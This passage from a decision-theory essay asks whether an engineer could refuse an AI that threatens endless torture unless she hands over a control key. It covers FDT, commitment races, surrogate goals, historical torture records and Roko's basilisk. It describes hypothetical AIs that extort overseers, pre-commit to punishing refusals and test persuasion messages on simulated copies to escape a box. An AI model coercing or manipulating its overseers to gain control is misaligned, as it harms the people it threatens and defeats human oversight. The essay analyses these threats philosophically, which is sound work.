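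It can be hard to tell whether two systems are running the same computation. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign's meaning is reversed abroad, and different things if it isn't. He argues that no further fact about the machines determines which it is. It would be similarly unclear whether an AI's statistical model of the engineer runs the same computation as she does, since it might resemble her reasoning in only some respects. MacAskill also finds it implausible that a tiny change in how a predictor works could reverse what a person ought to do.

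Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge part of this problem. FDT needs a map of what depends on the output of a decision procedure, and they say that how to draw one is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Until someone solves it, a person under threat has only a rough idea of what FDT advises.

### When the threat has already arrived

Suppose the AI has modelled the engineer's reasoning accurately enough for FDT to recommend refusing, but has made one of its rare mistakes and threatened her anyway. Many philosophers find it absurd that she should now accept the torture because a policy of refusing usually prevents threats.

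Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes the objection with a much smaller demand. A blackmailer threatens to reveal an indiscretion that would ruin the victim unless they make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain never to face anything like this again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The victim might well have avoided blackmail by being a different kind of person, but it is too late for that. Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

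Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, but the disagreement about blackmail remains.

A reader of Schwarz's essay objected in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin would cost $100,000, for example, FDT recommends paying a $1 demand when the blackmailer wrongly threatens more than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz answered that one only has to imagine a more reliable blackmailer. Both points are correct, because FDT's recommendation depends on both the size of the demand and the blackmailer's accuracy. However small the demand, FDT recommends refusing and being ruined if the blackmailer is accurate enough.

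Another reply is that the person reading the letter may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. If so, refusing ensures that the real person never receives a letter. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. His answer is good if the blackmailer predicts people from their habits, but weaker if an AI predicts them by running conscious simulations, because the engineer would then be in much the same position as Dave.

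MacAskill's own counterexample has no blackmailer. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box. If she had expected them to take the left box, she would have put no bomb in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The person is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict their actions again.

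FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because people who would do so almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates the principle, which any decision theory should respect, that someone who knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. But if burning were more than 10<sup>26</sup> times as bad as losing a dollar, FDT would recommend paying the $100. With endless torture in place of the bomb, FDT might well recommend paying, as MacAskill does.

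The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to keep FDT's advice without calling it rational. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail. The essay suggests making one general commitment now to do whatever one would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Someone who then refuses a threat is keeping that commitment, even if refusing is now irrational. In the essay's retelling of the bomb case, the person weeps and reaches for the safe box, but cannot bring themselves to break the commitment.

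Much of the disagreement arises because we can evaluate characters, dispositions and rules as well as acts, as MacAskill notes. It may be best for the engineer to be someone who refuses, and also best for her to give in once the threat has arrived. She cannot plan to do both, because if she would give in, she is not someone who refuses, and an accurate AI will predict this. But this argument is about which disposition to acquire, and it does not prove that refusing is still rational after the disposition has failed to protect her.

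Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who follow FDT do better overall. Schwarz accepts that selfish people might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT in a world like ours, but notes that among people already facing blackmail, followers of CDT do better. He adds that someone might set out to punish followers of FDT. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, another critique of the theory, answered a similar objection by pointing out that one can invent a world that punishes followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what people would do and not on which theory they follow, though they admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

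An AI that wanted someone to torture might look for people who would refuse, so that it had an excuse. Refusal would then attract threats rather than deter them. This is a fair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, since the AI responds only to what people would do, and FDT would recommend giving in to such an AI. To use refusal as a deterrent, a person therefore has to know something about the AI's motives as well as its accuracy.

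### Pride and good dispositions

Schwarz thinks a better way to design an agent that resists blackmail is to change what it cares about. Someone so proud that they would rather face ruin than submit should refuse even by the standards of causal decision theory (CDT). A blackmailer who knows this has no reason to threaten them. He says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about what happens to others.

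Suppose the engineer's pride makes submitting a loss of D to her, on top of the loss of humanity, H. Her total loss from complying is then H + D, so she will refuse if D is greater than T − H. If T is 1,000H, she must mind submitting more than 999 times as much as she minds human extinction. If T is infinite, no finite D is enough. Someone who cares enough about other people will refuse even if D is zero, because for them H is already greater than T.

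An advantage of this solution is that it doesn't require a theory of how her choice is linked to a prediction. She refuses because she prefers to, and it doesn't matter how the AI learns this. But she cannot acquire the preference just because it would be useful. The reader who defended FDT in 2022 also complained that Schwarz's approach blurs the distinction between a person's goals and their strategy for achieving them. That is a serious problem for someone designing an AI, who may want it to pursue a particular goal and nothing else. It matters less for people, whose pride and anger have always affected how they respond to threats.

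The philosopher David Gauthier suggested a third approach long before FDT. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that it is rational to have the dispositions that make one's life go best, and to act on them even when a particular act leaves one worse off. His main example was keeping agreements, since reliable people get chances to cooperate that cheats do not. Soares and Fallenstein credit his later work as a forerunner of their own.

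That later work supports the engineer less than one might expect. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), Gauthier held that carrying out a plan is rational only if one can still expect to do better by it than if one had never adopted it. For example, a driver will rescue a man dying in the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 when they reach town. Once he is safe he would rather keep the money, but paying still leaves him far better off than if he had not been disposed to pay, so by this test he should pay.

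The engineer's plan to refuse passes Gauthier's test only until it fails to deter the AI. Once the AI has threatened her, carrying out the plan means losing T, while without the plan she would have given in and lost H, which is smaller. By the same test, the AI should drop its threat after a refusal, because torturing her would leave it slightly worse off than if it had never threatened anyone. If the AI accepted Gauthier's view and she knew it, she could refuse safely.

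### When the AI commits first

Yudkowsky answered Armstrong's puzzle in 2010 by saying that he always pressed the reset button in such situations. An AI that knew him well enough to simulate him would know this and see no point in threatening him. Another commenter pointed out that the AI could have committed itself first. If it was already bound to threaten everyone and punish every refusal, his commitment would not deter it and would only get him punished. The commenter concluded that whoever made their commitment known first would have the advantage, so anyone who might ever want to blackmail someone should immediately announce that they will ignore all commitments to refuse.

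A commitment can influence only people who believe in it. Wei Dai asked under the same post why a human or an AI would verify an opponent's commitment, since they would be better off if the opponent could not commit. Someone replied that the AI might already have committed to punishing anyone who refused to inspect its code. Dai answered that he would inspect the code if he believed that, but asked how he would have come to believe it rather than the opposite. He would need evidence that the AI had made this commitment before he had any reason to inspect its code for others.

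Dai's question is a problem for any AI that needs its victim's cooperation to prove it is serious. The engineer may be unable to follow a proof about a superintelligent AI's code even if she tries, and an AI that knows this has less to gain from binding itself. But her ignorance won't protect her from an AI that bound itself without considering whether she would understand, or from one that can demonstrate its commitment by torturing someone else in front of her.

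The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the general danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first, but if both do it, they crash. Agents who care about consequences may likewise rush to commit themselves before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. If the AI has committed to punishing refusal and the engineer has committed to refusing, humanity survives, but she is tortured and the AI gains nothing.

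If the AI and the engineer both follow FDT, each may reason that a firm policy will make the other give way. FDT does not determine which of them should give way, so they would need a further principle for deciding whose policy should adapt to the other's.

Yudkowsky suggested a policy in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide, and he thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if he refuses, he accepts with a probability of slightly less than five in six. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they don't gain by demanding more than $5, but the two still usually reach a deal.

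A similar rule for threats would have the engineer give in just rarely enough to make threatening her unprofitable. Let G be the value of the key to the AI, C the cost of torturing her, and *y* the probability that she gives in. The AI can expect *y*G − (1 − *y*)C from threatening her, which is a loss if

*y* < C/(G + C).

If the key is worth a million times what the AI loses by carrying out the torture, she has to give in less than about once in a million times to deter the threat. She does not have to be perfectly firm, but even a slight chance that she will give in is enough to make the threat worthwhile for the AI. An ordinary robber risks prison or injury, which makes his loss, C, much larger, so his victim can give in far more often and still deter him.

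### An AI that offers to stop

Yudkowsky commented under Armstrong's post about the boxed AI that it seemed obvious to ignore all blackmail threats but respond to offers of mutually beneficial trades. He was not sure how to derive this rule from decision theory. The rule is also hard to apply when the torture has already begun.

A commenter imagined an AI that creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop permanently in exchange for something. The commenter argued that one should refuse if the AI began the torture in order to make this demand, but accept if it tortures them because it enjoys doing so, since its offer is then a real trade. Someone who replied agreed, but added that the enjoyment might itself be strategic, because the AI could have decided a billion years earlier to become something that enjoys torture so that it would have something to trade.

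The deciding factor is what the AI would have done if it had expected nobody to give in. Dai suggested a baseline in which each side goes about its own business without trying to influence the other. Another commenter objected that nothing makes this baseline special, since one can also describe an offer to make 100 paperclips as a threat to make 900 fewer than possible. Dai admitted that he could not define his baseline rigorously and was relying on a strong intuition.

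The AI's behavior would still give some evidence of whether it is making a threat or torturing for its own reasons. If it tortured people in secret for years before it met anyone who could give it what it wanted, it probably had its own reasons. If it tortures only the person who holds the key and mentions the key within a minute, it is almost certainly making a threat. Evidence between these extremes is harder to interpret, and an AI that planned to extort people later could fake most of it.

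The engineer may therefore have to choose without knowing the AI's motive. Let *r* be the chance that it would torture her whether or not it expected her to give in, and K the harm of doing what it asks. Suppose that it predicts her perfectly and would really stop if she gave in. A policy of giving in then leads to a harm of K. A policy of refusing leads to an expected harm of *r*T, because an AI that only wanted her to give in would never have started. Giving in is better if K is less than *r*T. If giving in means losing humanity, so that K is H, and T is 1,000H, she should give in if *r* is more than one in 1,000. So if she fears torture this much, the rule against giving in to threats protects humanity only when she is almost certain that the AI is torturing her just to make her give in.

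But an AI that tortures people because it enjoys doing so also has an obvious reason to start again after she gives it what it wants. The enjoyment that makes its proposal a trade therefore makes its promise to stop less believable. If it asked for something small in return for stopping for a year, she could see whether it kept its promise before agreeing to another year. She can't test the AI this way with the key, because once she has handed it over she has nothing left to withhold.

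### Surrogate goals

Other researchers expect that some threats will be made and refused, and try to make the result less terrible. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an AI a "surrogate goal", an extra aim whose only purpose is to attract threats. For example, the AI might care as much about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size as it does about preventing torture. A threatener could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening torture. If the threat failed and the threatener carried it out, the result would be a platinum sphere rather than torture.

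For this to work, the threatener must know about the surrogate goal and find it at least as useful a target as the original one. The AI must also give in to the new threats exactly as often as it would have to the old ones. Giving in less often would lead the threatener to go back to threatening torture, and giving in more often would invite more threats. Making a sphere may also take fewer resources than torturing someone, which could tempt a threatener to make threats more often.

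Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In their setting, people send representatives to bargain for them without knowing how the bargaining will go. They can instruct the representatives to play a different game with the same structure, in which a clash does less damage. If the representatives play the new game just as they would have played the old one, everyone does at least as well as they would have in the old one, whatever its outcome. The improvement is "safe" because nobody has to predict who will win.

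Suppose the engineer has handed control of the key to a representative that gives in to 70 per cent of threats. If T is 1,000H, her average loss from each threat of torture is 0.7H + 0.3T, or 300.7H. A perfect surrogate goal reduces this to 0.7H because it protects the victim from torture after a refusal. It does nothing to protect humanity when the representative gives in, so the AI still gets the key 70 per cent of the time.

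Later work examines what the parties would have to promise one another. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé study players that act through computer programs able to read each other's code. They find conditions under which each player has its own reason to adopt such an improvement. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do. One kind is disarmament, in which players give up certain actions. In another, players promise that the result of a "token game", in which they only announce moves, will determine what they do in the real game.

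A human could not easily use a surrogate goal directly. The engineer cannot decide to dread a platinum sphere as much as endless torture, and an AI that predicts her well would detect the pretense. She could give the key to a machine with a surrogate goal, but as long as she could override the machine, the AI could still threaten her. If she could not override it, a machine that always refused would work just as well, unless she wanted the machine to remain open to bargaining.

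The promises that Sauerberg and Oesterheld study are closer to what people can do, since countries already disarm and let inspectors check. The engineer and the AI could agree to settle their dispute by a token game and accept the result without torture. But checking afterwards whether the AI kept its promise is useful only if she or someone else could punish the AI for breaking it, and she could do little to an AI that controls the building she is in.

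## Whether a human could hold to a refusal

A policy of refusing protects the engineer only if she would carry it out, and people sometimes sincerely plan to refuse and then give in. As before, *y* is the probability that she gives in once the AI has threatened her. Deterrence depends on what the AI believes about *y* as well as on *y* itself, because the AI decides whether to threaten her before it sees what she does. If it cannot tell that she would refuse, her refusal may still save humanity but will not prevent the threat.

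To refuse reliably, a person needs to form a real intention to refuse, keep it while afraid, and keep it while in pain. These are separate abilities. Someone might hold out through years of fear and then give in within minutes of the first pain. Someone else might be able to bear the pain but never form the intention.

### How low the probability must be

The AI gains on average by threatening her whenever *y* is greater than C/(G + C), where G is what the key is worth to the AI and C is what it loses by punishing a refusal.

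| What the key is worth to the AI, if punishing a refusal costs it 1 | Threatening pays if she would give in more often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 time in 2 |
| 99 | 1 time in 100 |
| 999,999 | 1 time in 1,000,000 |

These numbers are only illustrations, but control of the world could easily be worth a million times as much to an AI as the resources it would use to torture one person. The formula also assumes that the AI carries out its threat after every refusal. A bluffing AI loses almost nothing when she refuses, so an even smaller chance that she gives in would make the threat worthwhile.

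Nobody could show by experiment that a person is this reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that people of some kind give in less than once in a million times, researchers would have to see about three million of them threatened and tortured without one giving in. An AI might learn more by examining her brain, but it would have to be almost certain of its reading. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance that she was an ordinary person who gives in half the time, its estimate of *y* would be at least one in 200.

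It may be easier to raise C than to lower *y*. Suppose a refused threat would alert other people, who would shut the AI down, and the AI minds being shut down a ninth as much as it wants the key. Threatening her then makes sense for the AI only if she would give in more than one time in ten. Some ordinary people might be able to refuse that reliably, at least for a short time.

### Forming the intention

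In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention, and if they do, the money will be in their account by ten in the morning. They are then free to change their mind and not drink the toxin.

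Once the money has arrived, the person will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, and they know this at midnight. They cannot plan to form the intention now and drop it in the morning, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" does not help either. Kavka concluded that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act itself. People cannot form an intention just because having it would be useful, and the same is true of beliefs.

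An engineer who would find endless torture worse than human extinction has much the same problem. She has an excellent reason to intend to refuse, because the intention might deter the AI. But she can foresee that if the AI threatens her anyway, she will prefer to give in. Her intention may feel easier to form because it is conditional, and if it deters the AI she will never have to act on it. Kavka did not think this removed the difficulty, and he had made similar points about conditional intentions in an earlier article, "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978).

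The puzzle does not arise for someone who cares more about humanity than about her own torture. She will still have a reason to refuse after the threat arrives, so she can intend to refuse, just as people intend to do other hard things. A convinced follower of functional decision theory (FDT) might manage it too, if she thinks refusing will still be rational. Kavka also allowed for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves.

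A plan passes Gauthier's test if carrying it out still leaves a person better off than if they had never adopted it. The plan to drink the toxin passes, because being a millionaire who is ill for a day is better than having neither the money nor the illness. Someone who accepts the test can therefore expect to drink the toxin, and so can intend to. The engineer's plan to refuse fails the test once the AI has threatened her with torture, so the test does not help her hold to her refusal.

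### Taking away the power to comply

In Kavka's story, the person's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests arranging a penalty for not drinking the toxin. The person could sign an agreement to give everything they own to their least favourite political party if they don't drink it, or hire a hitman to kill them if they don't. But the billionaire's contract forbids such tricks.

The engineer has signed no such contract, but a penalty would be of little use to her, because it would have to be worse than endless torture to keep her from giving in. Even if she had hired a hitman to kill her for handing over the key, she might well hand it over, since death would be a relief by comparison. She would do better to make herself unable to comply.

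Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a strange way to hold to a refusal in a case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he does not. The police will take fifteen minutes to arrive. Giving in looks hopeless because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car, and so does ignoring him, because he may kill one child to prove that he is serious. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He then asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks him to go on. The robber can do nothing to make him open the safe, so he has little reason to stay.

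The drug breaks the connection between the man's pain and what he does about it. He still feels the pain in full and is no braver than before. Destroying the only key would work in a similar way, as would a lock that nobody can open for ten years, and neither would require him to be brave.

Such a device deters the AI only if the AI knows about it and believes it is irreversible. Otherwise, the AI may torture the engineer for a key that no longer exists. She must also have no other way to help, because if she could rebuild the key or talk a colleague into handing over a spare, the AI could torture her until she did. Parfit's drug has the further weakness that it wears off. The robber had only a quarter of an hour, but an AI that controlled the building could wait until the engineer was rational again.

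Destroying the key may also be a serious loss if people will need it later, perhaps to repair the controls. They could instead divide it among several people so that it works only if all of them cooperate. Suppose that ten people each hold a part, and each has a one in four chance of giving in. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten give in is

(1/4)<sup>10</sup>,

which is slightly less than one in a million. Ten quite ordinary people could then be as reliable as one almost superhuman engineer. But their chances would not really be independent, because the same AI would be threatening all of them. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that it knew of a method that breaks everybody, the probability of losing the key would be at least one in 1,000, however many people held a part. Giving each of them a complete key would be worse still, since the AI would need only one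 person to give in.

Parfit (2001) used cases like the robbery in "Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality" to argue that it can be rational to make oneself ignore threats, yet irrational to ignore a threat when the result will be disastrous. He added that the belief that such an act is rational could be useful without being true. An engineer who relies on that belief could lose it just when she needs it, but her beliefs no longer matter if she has already destroyed the key.

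### Fear before any pain

If the engineer still has the key, she must first endure the wait between the threat and any pain, which can be very unpleasant in itself. In *Neurobiological Substrates of Dread* (2006), the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 people while giving them electric shocks to the foot after delays of up to about half a minute. The participants then chose between shocks of different strengths after different delays. Most preferred to get a shock over with sooner, and more than a quarter would take a stronger shock to avoid a longer wait.

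Those volunteers knew that the shocks were safe and that they could leave. The engineer has neither assurance, and she cannot end her dread by getting the torture over with, because the torture would never end. She can end the dread only by giving in or by making it impossible for herself to give in.

The Spanish Inquisition, the church court that hunted heretics in Spain and its colonies, made use of prisoners' dread of torture. According to *Does Torture Work?*, a review of the political scientist Ron Hassner's book *Anatomy of Torture* (2022), inquisitors found that torture often worked better on prisoners who had spent a long time locked up, worrying about the pain to come. They might leave someone in a cell for months or years between sessions, and an AI could wait at least as long.

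Fear also makes it harder to think. *Accuracy of Eyewitness Memory for Persons Encountered During Exposure to Highly Intense Stress* (2004), by the psychiatrist Charles Morgan and colleagues, reports a study of more than 500 members of the US armed forces at survival school, where instructors hold trainees in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. Trainees went through two interrogations of about 40 minutes each, a high-stress one with real physical confrontation and a low-stress one without it. A day after their release, some of them tried to pick out their interrogators from a live line-up. Thirty per cent correctly identified the high-stress interrogator, compared with 62 per cent for the low-stress one.

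This study measured memory, not how often people under stress give in. But many of the trainees could not recognise a face they had been looking at for more than half an hour, even though they were healthy, had prepared for the experience and knew it was an exercise. An engineer whose refusal depended on remembering a long argument about decision theory might lose track of it.

People who resist a threat can still give in once they see that it is real. In *Evidence Gained from Torture*, Franklin repeats a story about three members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, whom the security forces suspected of planting a bomb. They stayed silent when an officer asked where it was, and again when he threatened to kill them. He then shot one dead, and the other two talked immediately. The story comes from the officer himself, who had an obvious reason to present the killing as effective,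 so it may not be true.

Resisting the threat to copies takes a different kind of steadiness, because Dave feels no pain while he decides and needs to hold out only until he has switched the machine off. Weak evidence suggests that people overestimate their ability to do even this. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in typed conversations with people who were sure that no AI could persuade them to release it. As he recounts in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), the first two let him out. He then played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He has kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether he used threats, and five games against volunteers who knew he was human cannot give a reliable success rate.

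A real AI that could copy Dave could also practise on the copies. Suppose it has 10,000 different messages, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of persuading him. The chance that at least one would work is about 99.995 per cent, and the AI could find out which by trying them all on copies before it showed the real Dave anything. His chance of resisting a message chosen this way could be close to zero, even if he would resist almost any message chosen at random.

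### How people have held out under torture

The best numbers on resistance to pain come from courts that tortured people legally and kept careful records. In *The Cost of Torture*, Hassner (2020) used the archives of the Spanish Inquisition, including a manuscript that covers 1,046 cases the Toledo tribunal heard between 1575 and 1610. According to *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blog post about the article, the inquisitors tortured 123 of these suspects, and 29 per cent of them confessed, which is about 36 people, leaving about 87 who did not.

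French courts got even fewer confessions. They tortured 785 people between 1500 and 1750, according to the political scientist Darius Rejali in *5 Myths About Torture and Truth* (2007), using methods that included crushing bones and pouring boiling oil on feet. The share who said anything ranged from 3 per cent in Paris to 14 per cent in Toulouse.

These figures contradict the common belief that everybody talks. But they may make resistance look easier than it was, because some of the people who stayed silent had nothing to confess. If 41 of the 123 people in Toledo were innocent and none of them confessed falsely, the 36 who gave in would be 44 per cent of the 82 who had something to hide. Innocent people also have a reason to keep quiet that the engineer lacks, because she has what the AI wants.

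The courts also limited the pain. Inquisitors were not supposed to shed blood, and Soyer (2017) notes that a doctor had to attend and could interrupt the session. According to *Physicians, the Spanish Inquisition, and Commonalities With Forensic Psychiatry*, the Inquisition used torture less often and less cruelly than other courts of the period. After 1670, French law barred courts from torturing the same person again unless new charges came up. Someone who held out to the end of the session therefore had a good chance of never being tortured again. In Spain, inquisitors sometimes released people who had not confessed if the other evidence against them was weak.

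Silence could therefore save a prisoner's life, because a confession could lead to execution. The engineer has the opposite incentive if she believes the AI, since she then expects that giving in will end the torture and holding out will only prolong it.

Some prisoners may also have believed that their pain had a purpose. Silverman's *Tortured Subjects*, a study of French criminal cases from 1600 to 1788, including transcripts of interrogations under torture, describes a religious culture in which physical suffering could be a path to redemption. The engineer's purpose, saving everyone else, might sustain her for a while too, but it is harder to guess what it would mean to her after a thousand years of pain.

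Hassner's records also show how quickly someone can give in. On 16 May 1596, inquisitors in Mexico City tied Pedro Rodríguez Saz's arms with a cord and told him to tell the truth. He insisted that the witnesses against him had lied. They tightened the cord once, and he called on Christ to help him. At the second turn he begged for mercy, and he went on to name people who had joined him in secret Jewish worship. According to the blog post, some suspects who had held out through years in prison broke quickly under torture, so how well they endured fear did not reliably predict how well they would endure pain.

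Training and loyalty do not remove the problem either. Franklin notes that John McCain, the future US senator, wrote in his memoirs that he gave his North Vietnamese torturers more information than he had intended. A prisoner of war who gives something away can recover and try to do better in the next session, but the engineer has only one secret, and she has no second chance once the AI has the key.

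She also cannot protect it with a lie. Opponents of torture often point out that people in pain will say anything, and Franklin agrees that their statements are unreliable unless someone can check them. Medieval jurists wanted judges to test confessions, so if a suspect described where he had buried the murder weapon, someone had to go and dig for it. An AI can check a key in a moment by trying it, and can continue the torture until it gets one that works.

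In *Intelligence and Interrogation*, a summary of his research, Hassner says that torture has at times forced people to reveal important truths, but that it is slow and tends to produce only fragments. The slowness is a serious problem for police looking for a bomb, but it would matter very little to an AI with unlimited time.

### Why endlessness is worse than intensity

The courts' figures come from torture that stopped. In Toledo, 29 per cent of suspects confessed. If an AI tortured people in repeated sessions, and each session broke that share of those still refusing, about 3 per cent would still be refusing after ten sessions and about one in 1,000 after twenty. Real people would not follow this pattern exactly. Those who hold out through the early sessions are probably the toughest, which would slow the decline, but exhaustion and injury would speed it up.

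Even an extraordinarily firm person would give in if the torture went on long enough. Suppose the engineer has only a one in a million chance of giving in on any given day. She then has about a 31 per cent chance of giving in within 1,000 years and about a 97 per cent chance within 10,000. If the daily chance never falls and the torture never ends, she is certain to give in eventually.

To keep her total chance of giving in below one in a million, she would have to become firmer over time. For example, her chance of giving in could be one in two million on the first day and halve each day after that, so that the chances for all the days added up to one in a million. Nothing in the records suggests that people become more resolute in this way, and no human torturer has been able to test it for long, because victims faint or die. An AI able to keep someone alive indefinitely might be able to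 prevent both.

Pain may also change what she wants. The earlier sums treated H, her loss if humanity dies out, and T, her loss from torture, as fixed. Horosphere argues that to someone who is being tortured badly enough, nothing matters more than making it stop. If so, an engineer who sincerely put humanity first before the torture might come to put herself first during it, and she would then give in because she preferred to. A promise to herself beforehand not to change her mind might delay this but could not rule it out.

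Her best hope of refusing an endless threat is therefore to need courage only briefly. If she can destroy the key within a minute of hearing the threat, she has to hold firm only for that minute. The AI may still torture her out of cruelty, or because it has bound itself to do so, but she will no longer be able to save herself by giving up humanity.

### Whether people would suffer for strangers

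The engineer's reason to hold out is the good of other people, most of whom she has never met. In *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues tested how much people care about strangers' pain. They paired 160 people anonymously and had one member of each pair choose between fewer shocks with less money and more shocks with more money. The chooser always kept the money, but the shocks would go to the chooser in half of the choices and to the partner in the other half. On average, choosers gave up about twice as much money to spare the stranger a shock as to spare themselves one.

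This result is encouraging because it suggests that many people are reluctant to benefit from harming others, even when nobody will know who did it. The engineer would be doing an extreme version of this if she handed over the key, since she would be sparing herself pain by harming everyone else.

But the participants gave up money to spare a stranger a shock and never had to take the shock themselves. The shocks were also mild enough for volunteers to tolerate. Someone might pay twice as much to protect a stranger and still refuse to trade places with them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can form an unselfish intention than that they would keep it under torture.

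### Distress about the basilisk

Of the three threats, only Roko's basilisk is known to have worried real people at length. No AI has threatened these people, so their experience can show only whether someone can hold to a refusal while afraid. The reports are scattered, and people have disputed them from the beginning. Roko's original post mentioned one person who had terrible nightmares, and Roko later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Other users thought that outsiders greatly exaggerated the panic.

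Yudkowsky wrote in the 2014 comment that LessWrong reproduces that, as far as he knew, "nobody has actually been bitten by it". He meant that nobody had given a future AI a real incentive to hurt them. This is consistent with the report of nightmares, because a person can lose a lot of sleep over a threat that would never work.

More recent accounts leave little doubt that some people do feel this fear. The closest thing to a figure is Raemon's estimate that about one distressed new user a month wrote to LessWrong, which doesn't count the people who had heard of the basilisk and felt nothing. In 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which LaSota described coming to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead to being "tortured until the end of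 the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs.

Another LessWrong user advised remaining defiant to support the principle that blackmail rarely works. Horosphere agreed, all else being equal, but said that in the face of whatever punishment a basilisk might inflict, "I might have to give in". The later essay went further and claimed that a rational person who had already thought about the basilisk in depth would choose to speed up AI progress.

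Saying that one might give in is different from giving in. None of these accounts describes anyone who built an AI, or paid for one, because they feared punishment. Some frightened people look for reassurance, and others try to stop thinking about the subject. Roko himself concluded that nobody should build such an AI. A threatener gains nothing from these responses, so we can't estimate *y* by counting frightened people.

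The basilisk's demand is also too vague to be a good test of whether someone can hold to a refusal. The engineer either hands over the key or does not, and the AI can see which, but a person who fears the basilisk has to decide what would count as helping and how much would be enough. They might donate a little money and keep worrying, or do nothing and gradually forget about it. Someone else might help build AI for the salary without ever thinking about the basilisk, and an observer could not tell that person from one who had given in.

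## Whether saving oneself could justify sacrificing humanity

Even a person who could refuse the AI may wonder whether they have to. Suppose the threat against the engineer is real and the AI will spare her if she hands over the key. Could handing it over be morally permissible?

The best argument that saving oneself could justify sacrificing humanity gives everyone's interests equal weight. Let H and T now measure the two losses impartially, so that a year of the engineer's pain counts the same as a year of anyone else's. Suppose that each of the roughly 8 billion people alive would lose 40 years of good life, and that a year of torture is as bad as 100 years of good life are good. Extinction would then deprive the living of 320 billion good years, which is as bad as 3.2 billion years of torture. Endless torture would eventually exceed that total, or any other finite one. The engineer could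 therefore claim that she was not being selfish, since an impartial stranger would also want her to hand over the key.

The argument has three premises:

1. Suffering adds up over time without limit.
2. Losses to different people also add up, so that we can compare one total with another.
3. The value of humanity's future is finite.

Together, these premises imply that the engineer must give in, although she only needs to show that she may. A stranger who found the key would also have to hand it over to spare her, even if she begged him not to. Under the premises, she would be wrong to accept the torture so that 8 billion people could live. Most people would call her a hero for accepting it, which suggests either that a premise is false or that adding up losses does not determine what she may do.

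### Whether small harms add up

The premise about time is fairly safe. The same person lives through every year of the torture, and it is hard to believe that the billionth year matters less than the first. Adding across people is more controversial, because nobody lives through the combined losses of 8 billion people.

Yudkowsky tested this kind of addition in *Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2007). He asked whether it would be better to torture one person for 50 years or to put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of 3↑↑↑3 people, a number equal to an enormous tower of exponents. In his example, the specks have no further effects, such as car crashes. Many readers chose the specks, but Yudkowsky thinks they are the worse option.

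In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that our feelings about large numbers are unreliable. He cites studies in which people would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 of Ontario's wilderness areas than to protect one, and gave more towards saving one sick child than towards saving a group of eight. He also thinks the importance of saving one life cannot depend on how many people exist on the far side of the universe.

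The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends the same conclusion in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* with a series of small steps. Boiling 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees is surely worse than boiling one person at 200 degrees, and boiling 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees is worse still. If every step makes things worse, then putting some enormous number of people in mildly uncomfortable water must be worse than boiling one.

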